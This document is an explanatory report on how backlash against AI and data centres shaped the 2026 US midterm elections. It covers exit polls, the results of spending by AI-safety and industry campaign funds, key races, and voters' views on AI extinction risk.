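*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, the Californian legislator behind SB 1047, won seats in the House.

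In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they generally voted for Republicans anyway. So data centres probably helped Democrats at the margin without making many Republicans change sides. Voters' leading concerns were the economy, democracy and Trump himself (CBS News, 2026).

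Republicans had other reasons to lose. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Similar candidates might have won even if nobody had been talking about AI.

The campaign funds on both sides of the AI debate claimed success. Their results, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, need some care:

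| Fund | Wants | Spent | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, funded partly by Anthropic | Stricter AI rules | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen and others | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |

The industry's fund did better on these figures, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election, and candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency funds had lost nine of them. Much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million against Brown alone, so the count does not separate the AI funds' results from those of the cryptocurrency funds.

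A more direct test came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Miller and colleagues attribute his defeat to Big Tech's money, but NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him while Public First spent $15 million to help him. Either the attacks were more effective than the support, or voters chose someone else for reasons unrelated to AI. Both funds then largely stayed out of the general election, so voters in November seldom saw them spend directly against each other.

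South Carolina's Senate race is the most striking sign that Republican voters may not follow Trump on AI. He had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 and chose the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. A fund linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million on her in the last weeks, but she lost. She may have lost for other reasons, though, since national anger also cost Republicans seats where nobody mentioned AI.

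Fear of extinction was probably a small part of all this. By election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, but that covers everything from lost jobs to higher electricity bills. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6 per cent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculated that a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI highly as an issue. AI may have become more important to voters over the summer, but the most visible change was growing anger about data centres.

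The election made AI more partisan among politicians than polls suggest it is among voters. Greg Casar, who wrote the ban on superintelligence with Sanders, said that defending people's livelihoods, liberty and safety against "AI billionaires" should be among the first aims of House Democrats, according to Miller and colleagues. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Hearings could reveal facts that worry Republicans too, but they will also put Democrats in the news as the people who warn about AI. Republicans became more sceptical about climate change when Democrats were in the news warning about it. Any law would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
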